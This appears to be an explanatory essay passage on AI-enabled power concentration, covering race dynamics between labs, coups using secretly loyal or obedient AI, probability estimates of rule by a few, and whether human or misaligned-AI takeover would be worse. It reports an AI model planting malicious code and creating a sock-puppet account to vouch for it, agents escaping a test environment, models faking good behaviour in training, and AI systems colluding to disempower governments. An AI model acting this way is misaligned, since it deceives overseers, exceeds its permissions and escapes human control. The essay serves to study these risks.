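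Yudkowsky's proposal for that task also answers the question of who benefits. Nobody gets to own the world, and the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. People can object to this, and Yudkowsky admits that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The extrapolation begins with the humans alive now and lets them decide later whether to include chimpanzees, and anyone who believes that one nation or religion should rule has to hope that everyone else would come to agree.

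No developer can offer this today. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the two main problems are that the procedure would be extremely hard to implement and that people's values may not converge even on reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says it should be attempted only by someone extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated goals. A more modest promise, such as joint control by several governments, could serve the same purpose if rivals accepted it.

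### "Our side must win" and "no side may take all"

Worry about control made these rivalries worse when people concluded that their own side must win. They can also conclude that no side may take everything, including their own. In the earlier example, suppose that B promises to share control, and that this lowers A's enmity from 0.8 to 0.4. A now prefers to stay out, the risk remains at 20 percent, and A's expected value is 0.48 instead of the 0.30 it would get from racing. B gains as well, unless it thinks a shared future is worth less than three eighths of one it controls alone. (This assumes that B feels the same enmity as A did, so that a race would also be worth 0.30 to B.)

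OpenAI's founders wanted nobody to have sole control of AI, and they tried to ensure this by getting ahead of Google. Google couldn't easily tell OpenAI from a company that simply wanted to win. Sutskever and Brockman eventually applied the principle to their own side when they opposed giving Musk sole control, which helped to cost OpenAI its main source of money. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, saying that it hadn't been able to raise enough as a nonprofit.

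Creating more AI developers to balance the existing ones can also raise the risk. In 2016 Brockman wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But two months earlier, Sutskever had acknowledged that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, while still sharing the benefits. Giving more people a say over a few developers, and a share of what they produce, spreads power without making unsafe AI easier to build.

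As with the windfall clause, the difficulty is getting a rival to believe that the winner will keep its promise. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he might keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary", and Altman testified that he was very uncomfortable with Musk's refusal to commit in writing. In the example, A stays out of the race only if it is at least 64 percent sure that B will keep its word. If A is only 50 percent sure, it joins the race, and both do worse than if B were honest and A trusted it.

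OpenAI's promises have the same weakness. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival can't know in advance whether OpenAI would help it. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left a nonprofit board in control. Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether a court would hold OpenAI to its original mission, but it failed because he sued too late.

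Promises between countries are even harder to enforce, because no court has authority over them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would accept the monitoring needed to verify limits on superintelligence, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. Proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

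They are more hopeful about sharing alignment research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since it would have gained nothing from a Soviet accident. Neither the United States nor China would gain from the other losing control of a superintelligence. Sharing alignment research wouldn't reveal what the United States intended to do if it won. But Chinese researchers could test the research straight away, whereas nobody can check a promise about superintelligence until someone has built it.

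## How AI that obeys a few people could disempower everyone else

Developers who fear a rival's victory assume that the winner could use AI to rule everyone else. To do that, a small group would need AI that reliably obeyed it and a way to use that AI to control people who resisted. MIRI thinks a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, in which case it wouldn't obey the group and the plan would fail. Most people who write about AI and dictatorship assume that someone will eventually get obedient AI, and ask what would happen next.

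*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned AI takes only actions that its operator would approve of, while a value-aligned AI follows an impersonal system of values. An intent-aligned AI would obey a would-be dictator whom a value-aligned AI might refuse to help. Narrow alignment is therefore intent alignment with very few operators. Borretti thinks the result also depends on how many obedient superintelligences there are. A single superintelligence could give its operator a world state, a few could concentrate power, and many would lead to a "MAD World", a name that recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

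### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators need many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can ignore orders. Large projects have also needed huge numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade these people that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

Rose Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that leaders may no longer have to win over soldiers, officials and engineers if AI systems can do their work. The same could happen inside an AI company, leaving fewer employees to notice a plot and object. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, discusses how a small group could use AI to seize power.

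The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each person independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so. A plot that needs 100 people then has about a 37 percent chance of staying secret, and one that needs 1,000 has a 0.004 percent chance. If the plotters instead use 1,000 copies of one AI model, the copies will tend to obey or refuse together because they have all had the same training, so adding more of them hardly raises the risk of exposure.

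If developers trained the model to refuse to help with a coup, and the training worked, every copy would refuse. But a decision that thousands of soldiers used to make separately would then depend on whoever trained the model, and on whether anyone could change the model afterwards.

A small group would gain most if it also had much better AI than everyone else. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and they might restrict access further as models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability, but worries that this could change if AI begins to improve AI very quickly. If research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

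The trailing company might speed up too and make the same discoveries three months later. So this lead is dangerous mainly if the leader can do something irreversible in those three months, such as disabling its rivals' computers. If fast progress soon slows down, or if competition keeps the best models on public sale, many people will have AI about as good as the leader's.

### Taking over a government

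Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Hadshar describes several ways AI could make them easier, starting with its use in the armed forces. Officials might train military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. The head of state could then order the systems to seize the capital without needing any officer to agree.

Someone at an AI company could also make a model secretly loyal to a small group. The model would do its job well and pass its tests until that group needed it. If it helped to develop later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army might eventually deploy one. Outsiders would find this especially hard to detect if the company's AI was far more advanced than their tools for inspecting it. A group with a large advantage in hacking might not need a secretly loyal model, because it could take over or disable many military systems at once.

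The plotters might not need to control the whole army. A few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the forces not to intervene. Armies will presumably test autonomous weapons carefully before relying on them, but fear of an enemy could make them rush.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's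 ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Both sides in this dispute had reason to worry, though neither was attempting a coup. A company that can alter the army's models could, in principle, give them a secret loyalty. A government that accepts no limits on its use of AI could give it orders that human soldiers or analysts would refuse. Taking control from one side gives more to the other unless courts or legislatures can check both.

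Hadshar also considers a group whose AI is so far ahead that the group could overpower a country directly, through superhuman strategy and persuasion or by quickly building a secret military force. She regards this as more speculative. A group that took over one government would still be a long way from ruling the world, since no country produces more than a quarter of the world's output. A coup in the country with the best AI would be a large step towards ruling the world, but other countries would have time to respond unless that country's lead was enormous.

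### Power through money and information

A small group might also become so rich that it didn't need to seize power. Governments have a practical reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work, pay taxes and rarely rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could serve those companies and lose little by neglecting everyone else. Elections might continue, but events could move too fast for a vote every few years to have much influence.

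In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version of this in which voters are getting rich. They elect whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Most people go along with it because their lives are improving. A large income for everyone would therefore not be enough to give people a say in these decisions.

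More extremely, one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It would have 99 percent of the world's output after about 25 years. A company that started with 1 percent and grew at the same rate would need about 40 years. If the country's economy doubled every year instead, it would reach 99 percent in less than nine years.

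These numbers assume that nobody copies the leader's technology, cuts off its supplies or attacks it. Other countries could do all of these things over 25 years and would have good reason to. So outgrowing the world is plausible only if growth is extremely fast or the leader can keep its best AI to itself. Hadshar accepts that many complications make this outcome less likely. She adds that the leader might be first to claim resources in space, which could help it stay ahead if it can defend them.

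People could resist all this more easily if they understood what was happening. Companies and governments can keep their most capable AI secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without good AI to follow. Many people may come to rely on AI advisers, which could be biased, intentionally or not, towards the companies that made them. Someone with superior AI could also lobby each legislator with arguments and offers designed for that person. Hadshar says that nobody yet knows how well such persuasion would work, and that researchers have studied this part of the problem least.

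She uses an invented company, Apex AI, to show how money and information could together give a company power. In 2029 Apex automates AI research, and the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council to stay ahead of China. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's economic models predict that this would let China overtake the United States and wreck the economy, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to, because their AI already writes and evaluates most of the council's proposals.

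The executives in the Apex story want power and use AI to get it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. The Apex story is only an illustration, and it depends on nobody outside the company being able to check the advice. If the president could have asked a competitor's AI for a second opinion, the bad forecast might not have worked.

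### Why it might be hard to undo

Past dictatorships have fallen because soldiers changed sides, workers went on strike, foreign armies invaded or the dictator died. A ruler with enough obedient AI would have much less to fear from any of these. If AI ran the economy and the armed forces, work would continue during a strike, and an uprising would face machines that obeyed orders to suppress it. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI could also keep carrying out the ruler's wishes after the ruler died, so the regime might survive.

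AI might also correct a traditional weakness of dictatorships, which is that leaders have trouble processing information and making good decisions. A ruler with good AI advisers could make fewer of the mistakes that help bring regimes down.

This much security requires nearly complete automation. If a regime still needed human engineers to repair its power stations, those engineers could refuse. A ruling group could also break up, since an AI that obeyed several people would need a rule for what to do when they disagreed. The danger of permanent rule is therefore greatest if one person can command AI that does almost everything.

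### How likely is rule by a few?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The research organisation Forethought published the work in its newsletter in November.

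Most of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected head of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8 percent. nonplus thinks the main obstacle for a company is its own government, which could notice the danger and intervene.

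That seems a good reason to put company leaders lower, though secret loyalties would weaken it. A government can't act against a danger it hasn't noticed, and if its security services use the company's models, it may rely on those models to notice. The estimates also show a difficulty with asking governments to control AI companies. As Hadshar points out, more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. The risk from officials depends partly on which powers the government gets. The power to halt a training run, which MIRI wants governments to have, would be much less useful to a dictator than the power to give orders to the finished AI.

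The figures combine gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. nonplus gives wide ranges. Splitting a big guess into smaller ones can reveal what someone is assuming, but it doesn't add evidence, and small errors can multiply. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, the whole route has a 13 percent chance. If the right figure for each step is 50 percent, the chance is only 6 percent.

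The 23 percent also applies only if people solve alignment, so an overall probability has to include the chance that they don't. Paul Christiano's rough estimate is that the odds of AI takeover are about even if AI development proceeds at full speed. On that estimate, the chance of takeover by misaligned AI would be 50 percent, the chance of rule by a few would be 11.5 percent (23 percent of the remaining half), and the chance of neither would be 38.5 percent.

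| Chance of misaligned catastrophe | Rule by fewer than 25 people | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 69.3% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 38.5% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Rule by a few is more likely than misaligned catastrophe if the chance of catastrophe is below about 19 percent, and several public estimates of AI risk are lower than that. If catastrophe has a 50 percent chance, it is more than four times as likely as rule by a few, but the 11.5 percent chance of rule by a few would still be hard to dismiss. If the company figure is right, company leaders would be in charge without any government's help in about 4 percent of all futures.

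The table assumes that people build superintelligence and can avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI only by solving alignment. They might instead avoid it by agreeing not to build superintelligence, and then the 23 percent wouldn't apply. That figure might also be too low or too high, depending on how alignment got solved. A single secret project that solved it would be well placed to take over, while an open international effort would leave many governments with the same knowledge.

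### Could a superintelligence really serve one person?

Some people who fear misaligned AI think rule through superintelligence is very unlikely, because anyone who tried it would probably die along with everyone else. They argue that building a superintelligence that serves one person's real wishes is almost as hard as building one that serves everybody's.

If a billionaire told a superintelligence to make Mars habitable as fast as possible, an AI that followed this literally might take Earth apart, because the job needs vast amounts of material and Earth is nearby. The billionaire could add an instruction to leave Earth fit for people, but the AI would still have to decide how much damage was acceptable. No list of instructions would cover every case, so the AI would have to make many judgements of its own.

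A better AI would try to do what the billionaire meant. It would need to know whether he would trade half the redwoods in California for reaching Mars a few months sooner, and how much force he would want it to use if the authorities objected. Asking him about every such choice would take far too long, so it would have to predict his answers, including to questions he had never considered. He might not realize that some results would horrify him until he saw them.

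Even a perfect prediction of the billionaire's answers might not establish what he wants, because people contradict themselves. His answer might depend on whether the AI described a choice in terms of speed or loss. He might give an order when drunk and regret it the next day. The AI would also change him by talking to him. If it only needed his approval, it could make him easier to please, and he might end up approving whatever it did.

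To avoid that, the AI would have to care about what the billionaire would want after careful thought, and about what kind of person he would be willing to become. This is very close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, with one person in place of humanity. It might even be harder with one person, because the developers would have to specify whose wishes counted, protect that person when he was asleep or confused, and give nobody else any weight except as he would wish. If they got this slightly wrong, the billionaire might end up no better off than the rest of humanity.

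People who make this argument accept that rule by a few would be a serious danger if someone solved the alignment problem. Developers who could work out everyone's considered wishes might easily narrow the target to one person's. Some people's considered wishes would include equal concern for everyone, and many others would at least want to live among happy people, but a cruel person's might be terrible. How bad rule by a few would be compared with rule by misaligned AI is a separate question, and they argue that most attempts to build AI that obeys a few people would fail long before it arose.

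This argument works well against an owner who gives a superintelligence an enormous task and leaves it unsupervised. But a ruler could instead use an AI that did limited jobs, stopped when it was unsure and waited for an answer. That AI wouldn't need a complete model of the ruler's wishes. It would be slower, which would matter a great deal to a ruler with close rivals, but much less once the ruler had beaten them.

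MIRI has a more basic objection that would also apply to this cautious AI. If nobody can reliably give a superintelligence any particular goal, nobody can make it want to stop and ask. So the case against rule through superintelligence depends mostly on this engineering claim, and less than it first seems on the complexity of one person's wishes. This claim is also a reason to expect a high chance of misaligned catastrophe, so someone who accepts it should use the bottom row of the table or go lower still. They can leave the 23 percent unchanged, because that figure already assumes that alignment works.

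### Seizing power with weaker AI

A dictator might not need superintelligence to disempower everyone else. Governments can keep control of people with mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI that helps the security services identify opponents. These probably require much less capable AI than wiping out humanity would, so a would-be ruler could succeed before anyone built a system capable of killing everyone.

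The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) says that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, and has become a crucial tool of repression. AI also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. The balance could shift towards rulers if a government restricted citizens to weaker models while keeping the best ones for its police.

Weaker AI is also easier to control, since people can test it, correct it and switch it off. It can still disobey, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. But a dictatorship can tolerate many mistakes. If one in ten people its surveillance system flags as dissidents isn't one, the police will arrest some innocent people, and others may become even more afraid to speak.

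A coup would require more trust in AI than surveillance does. The plotters would have to give AI systems control of weapons, and they couldn't bring in many people to supervise those systems, because someone might expose the plot. Having weapons and little human supervision would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. Cotra describes a related danger between countries. If American and Chinese forces both came to depend on misaligned AI, their systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

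A human coup may therefore be hard to tell from an AI takeover while it is happening. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about Hadshar's work, mentions the objection that most takeovers will involve both people and AI systems seeking power. A coup attempt might begin with a general giving orders and end with the AI systems ignoring him. In the table of probabilities, this would count as misaligned catastrophe, even though a human attempt to seize power caused it.

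Hadshar suggests that people who want power may be less willing to use AI in a coup if they think it might turn on them. This fear could protect everyone, but it depends on how dangerous they believe the AI is. If several people could attempt a coup, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, just as with the launch of a dangerous AI.

A regime that relied on weaker AI would also be less secure than one with a loyal superintelligence. It would still need some human workers, and a foreign power with better AI might defeat it. This insecurity might push its leader to build superintelligence, and if alignment remained unsolved, the leader would probably die with everyone else. The earlier calculation gives only about a 1 percent chance of lasting rule by a few if the chance of misaligned catastrophe is 95 percent. But it leaves out small groups that take power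 before superintelligence arrives, and some of those groups would then decide whether anyone built it.

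## Whether rule by a few would be as bad as rule by misaligned AI

Anyone who dismisses the question of who controls AI has to believe that rule by a few humans would be far better than rule by misaligned AI. Otherwise, aligning a superintelligence to one person might only replace one catastrophe with another. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, lists a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AI systems or by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own employees.

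The comparison depends on whether one cares most that people now alive survive and live well, that they keep some say in what happens to them, or how good the future is over millions of years. A ruler who made everyone rich and never let them vote would leave them comfortable but powerless. If he also used the galaxy's resources to build monuments to himself, the long-run future would be bad too.

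Nearly everyone would lose their say under either rule by a few or rule by misaligned AI, so most of the disagreement is about people's welfare and the long-run future.

### Davidson's comparison

Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. He expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and people can still often behave badly without being caught, because nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely during training, and can reward it for kindness and honesty far more often than any parent rewards a child. Davidson thought the AI models of early 2025 were already nicer and more honest than most people.

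The right comparison is between the kind of person who would seize power and the kind of AI that would, since a randomly chosen human is unlikely to take over the world. Both are probably worse than average. The person is likely to be self-obsessed and callous. The AI's training must have failed at least partly, or it wouldn't have seized power.

Those who take over tend to have extreme values. This may count more heavily against AI, because AI values could vary more than human values do. Most people like happiness, friendship and games, whereas an AI might care about something that means nothing to anyone. So even if AI values were better on average, their extremes could be much worse.

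Davidson then corrects this picture, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how willing they are to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their goals are. Developers might give an AI kind goals but fail to make it accept correction.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Score everyone's values so that the average human gets 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average AI gets 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose that the 2.3 percent of humans and 16 percent of AIs with the least restraint would seize power if they could. The average values of those who do so depend on how closely restraint goes with good values:

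| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average AI that seizes power | Average human who seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 0.6 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| 1 | −3.6 | −2.4 |

The AI is better than the human if the correlation is below about 0.45, and worse if it is higher. The correlation could also differ between the AI and the human. Davidson thinks that a takeover is only moderate evidence that an AI has bad goals, but that it could select very strongly for bad people. With correlations of 0.3 for the AI and 0.8 for the human, the AI scores −0.4 and the human −1.9.

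That selection would be weaker if many ordinary people would also seize power given the chance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. A human ruler might then be closer to average than Davidson fears, although ordinary people seldom get the chance.

Davidson also worries about cruelty. A human ruler might hurt people out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with alien goals would have no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer. This risk could outweigh many other considerations for people who think some futures are worse than extinction. However, callous people often behave badly to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world amid great abundance would have less need to.

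He also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely smart, so he expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling another power's threats. A human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

In the revised version that Forethought published, he writes that he is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". One LessWrong reader came to the opposite view from the same arguments, though with significant uncertainty.

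### How much depends on alignment being easy

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Davidson was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He expected companies to rely much more on training that rewards AI for completing tasks, and he thought this would make good values harder to instil. Davidson largely accepts the point about training. An AI that spends most of its training on automated tasks might learn to finish on schedule and use resources well, but learn kindness only incidentally. If it took over, it might waste large parts of the future. Davidson suggests training an AI software engineer inside a virtual company with colleagues and customers, where developers would sometimes check how it treated them.

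Another, more fundamental objection in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards. If so, its kindness would be almost no evidence of what it would do with power, and Davidson's estimate of the average AI would have no basis.

Evidence since then is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel in 2026 about a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the code. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether any good enough learner will find the concept of goodness, a researcher known as Davidad argues that leading models have recently come to grasp what goodness is, instead of merely mirroring human values.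 Both observations could be accurate, since a model can understand goodness well without pursuing it.

Greenblatt also worries that the long-run values Anthropic gives its models could take hold more firmly than the rules against seizing power. From Davidson's point of view, that would be one of the less bad failures, because the AI would disempower everyone in pursuit of goals that many people might partly share.

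The takeovers worth comparing depend on the decision being made. One commenter pointed out that for someone deciding whether to work on alignment, the average misaligned AI is less relevant than one that developers only just failed to align. Such an AI would probably keep more human values than most misaligned AIs, so the gap between narrow failure and narrow success could be smaller than the gap between the average failure and the average success.

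### Would a human ruler keep other people alive?

Davidson's critics have a stronger case about extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone else dead. Once people have food and shelter, most of what they want, whether it is love, admiration or being feared, requires other people to be alive.

One reader replied with the example of Hitler, who had to protect his inner circle because he needed its help. The reader thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred. A ruler might also come to prefer AI companions, which could be funnier, more attractive and harder working than people.

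Greenblatt earlier estimated that takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of humanity in expectation. Human rulers would have to be extraordinarily murderous to kill as many on average. On survival alone, then, rule by a few looks considerably better for most people, but the average is a poor guide to the risk for members of a group that a particular ruler hates.

Distance might protect the long-run future from a bad ruler. Power-hungry people usually care about what happens around them, and few have strong wishes about other galaxies. One commenter therefore imagined a universe that was unpleasant near the dictator and pretty good everywhere else. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allowed would send machines to collect all the matter within reach and would have no reason to leave any for other people.

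### If small differences in values ruin everything

Many arguments for fearing misaligned AI rely on the idea that value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single element of human values could make the future worthless. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. The worry is that two sets of goals can lead to the same everyday choices but different uses of a galaxy. A powerful agent would search a vast range of strange possibilities for the one that best suited its goals, with no guarantee that anyone else would like it.

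Carlsmith applies this reasoning to humans. Some of his friends would be happy with endless bliss or with life inside a perfect simulation, but Yudkowsky regards both outcomes as losing nearly everything. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and end in different towns. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think people should give to charity, but taken to extremes, the utilitarian's morality might lead to a universe full of drugged rats, and the believer's to everyone singing God's praises inside giant jewelled cubes.

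Selfishness makes the problem worse. If Bob and Sally each want everything for themselves, their values have the same form, but they want opposite outcomes.

Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that humans would come to agree if they thought carefully enough, and notes that MIRI gives a reason to doubt it. Failed predictions correct people's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects their goals. MIRI uses this to explain why a superintelligence could end up with any values after reflection, and the same could happen to a human. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, also doubt that people will agree by default on what the best future is, and think someone would have to try very hard to bring that future about.

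If tiny differences in values always ruin the future, nobody can trust anyone else with great power. Carlsmith extends this reasoning until a person can't even trust their future self, who might have read a book or fallen in love in the meantime. He doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky. But people who argue against AI on the grounds that value is fragile have to accept either that value is less fragile than they claim, in which case some misaligned AIs might also produce a decent future, or that most human rulers would ruin the future too.

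An intermediate view is that human values are similar enough for a human ruler's choices to be good for other people, while AI values are not. Suppose a ruler scores a million possible futures, the scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 with yours, and the average future is worth nothing. The ruler's favourite future would then give you about 90 percent of what your own favourite would. If the correlation disappears among the most extreme futures, the ruler's favourite would give you nothing. The intermediate view therefore requires that human values still agree with one another about extreme futures, and that human and AI values do not. That may be true, since humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody can yet test it.

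Carlsmith thinks many humans would do much better than an AI that turned the universe into paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal. He expects them to be better both at not killing everyone and at making the future a nice place to live. He is wary of judging people this way, because societies have never depended on everyone having the same values and have relied partly on nobody having enough power to impose theirs completely. A commenter on his essay added that population growth constantly fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and that hardly anyone thinks this makes life worse.

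### When a ruler has enough

The most hopeful argument for human rulers comes from a commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, who argues that people benefit less and less from each extra thing they own, so altruism would matter more than selfishness to anyone who controlled whole galaxies. People could also prevent the worst outcomes by making deals, and they would have to offer little because most of the others involved wouldn't care much either way.

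*Open Thread 415*, a follow-up to the essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold, giving away 1 percent of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

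These figures fit a society that still has taxes and many donors. Under a single ruler, what everyone else received would depend on that one person's generosity. Suppose the ruler gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of their own wealth, and a thousandth as much from each doubling of everyone else's. The ruler would always want more, but would still give away about 0.1 percent of the total. Everyone else would then share a thousand times today's total wealth after millionfold growth, but only a tenth of it after hundredfold growth. A ruler who cared nothing for other people would give them nothing at any level of growth, and one who hated them might spend money to make them miserable.

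Even if this argument succeeds, it may favour human rulers only slightly. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI wants that can be fully satisfied too. Greenblatt thinks that even a faint preference for human survival might be enough to make an AI spare people. The argument gives human rulers an advantage only if they are more likely than AI to care slightly about others. That seems probable, though less so for someone who seized power by force.

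A permanent underclass would have no say, even if it were rich by the standards of 2026. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to a scenario that treats such an underclass as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. In the scenario, people can trade their claims on galaxies for assets on Earth, so the wealthy end up in control. The post points out that somebody would have to choose to allow such trades.

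### What one ruler would leave out

Rule by one person would also be a gamble on that person's idea of a good future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this with three kinds of people. A few are strongly committed to using distant resources for what is actually best. A few others want those resources for something incompatible, such as making copies of themselves. Everyone else is content with a good life nearby and lets the first two groups divide the rest of the universe. The model measures the future's value by the share of distant resources that goes to the first group.

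If one person in 10,000 belongs to each of the small groups, the expected value depends on how many people hold power:

| People holding power | Share of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 or more | 50% |

A single ruler would almost certainly not care about distant galaxies, so most of the potential value would be wasted. But this depends on how common suitably committed people are, which is very uncertain. Forethought's estimates range from one in four to one in a million. If the figure were one in four, the prospects under a single ruler would be much better.

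Having more people in power can also be dangerous if any one of them could destroy everything. If one person in 100,000 would do so, the expected value falls from 43 to about 39 percent with 10,000 people in power, and from 50 to 18 percent with 100,000. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could do this alone. In its models, the best number of people is between about 10,000 and a million, but it suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out fairness and the way coups select bad people.

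Dividing power among many people helps even if each of them cares little about the common good. Suppose everyone values spending on some shared good, such as preventing suffering, only a thousandth as much as spending on their favourite private project. No one would contribute to the shared good alone. But if at least 1,000 people agree to contribute equally, each gains at least as much from the combined contributions as they give up. A lone ruler with the same values would have no one to make such an agreement with and would spend everything on the private project.

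People in power also need someone to argue with. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obliging AI systems might never discover a mistake. Forethought expects most of the improvement in judgement to come from going from one powerful person to tens or hundreds. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a similar argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that societies benefit when some people develop unusual moral views, because a few of these views turn out to be advances even if most are mistaken.

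However, the members of a small ruling group would probably resemble one another. Twenty-five executives from the same company might add little more diversity than one. Forethought therefore considers coups by small groups a more urgent problem than a broader concentration of wealth. A misaligned AI would lack diversity just as a single ruler does, and may be worse if none of its goals overlap with anyone's.

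### For the people left out

Some people argue that, for an average person, obedient AI controlled by someone else is as lethal as misaligned AI. A ruler who needs no workers or soldiers might see everyone else as a burden or a threat. Using AI to kill them would be technically easier than a takeover by the AI itself, because the ruler's AI wouldn't have to escape anyone's control.

The two risks also add up. Suppose misaligned AI has a 30 percent chance of killing an ordinary citizen, and that if alignment works, there is a 20 percent chance that a ruler will do so. The citizen's total risk is 44 percent. Developers often argue that the danger of misalignment is worth accepting for benefits that everyone will share. That argument seems much weaker to somebody who expects few of those benefits and could be killed by a ruler even if the technology works as designed.

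Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this kind of choice the alignment dilemma, because AI that doesn't obey people threatens a takeover and AI that does threatens catastrophic misuse. They regard both risks as severe but avoidable with luck. The evidence doesn't establish that the two outcomes would be equally lethal. Most dictators want subjects, so an ordinary person would probably have a better chance of surviving under one than under a misaligned AI that needed Earth for materials. A persecuted minority could easily have a worse chance under the dictator.

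### Could either outcome be undone?

The best remaining reason to prefer a human ruler is that the world would have a better chance of recovering. A reader of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argued that all but the very worst human takeovers would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers. Humans die, change their minds and tend to value other people for their own sake. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, leaving no later generation to put things right, and any people it spared would probably be too weak to bargain with it.

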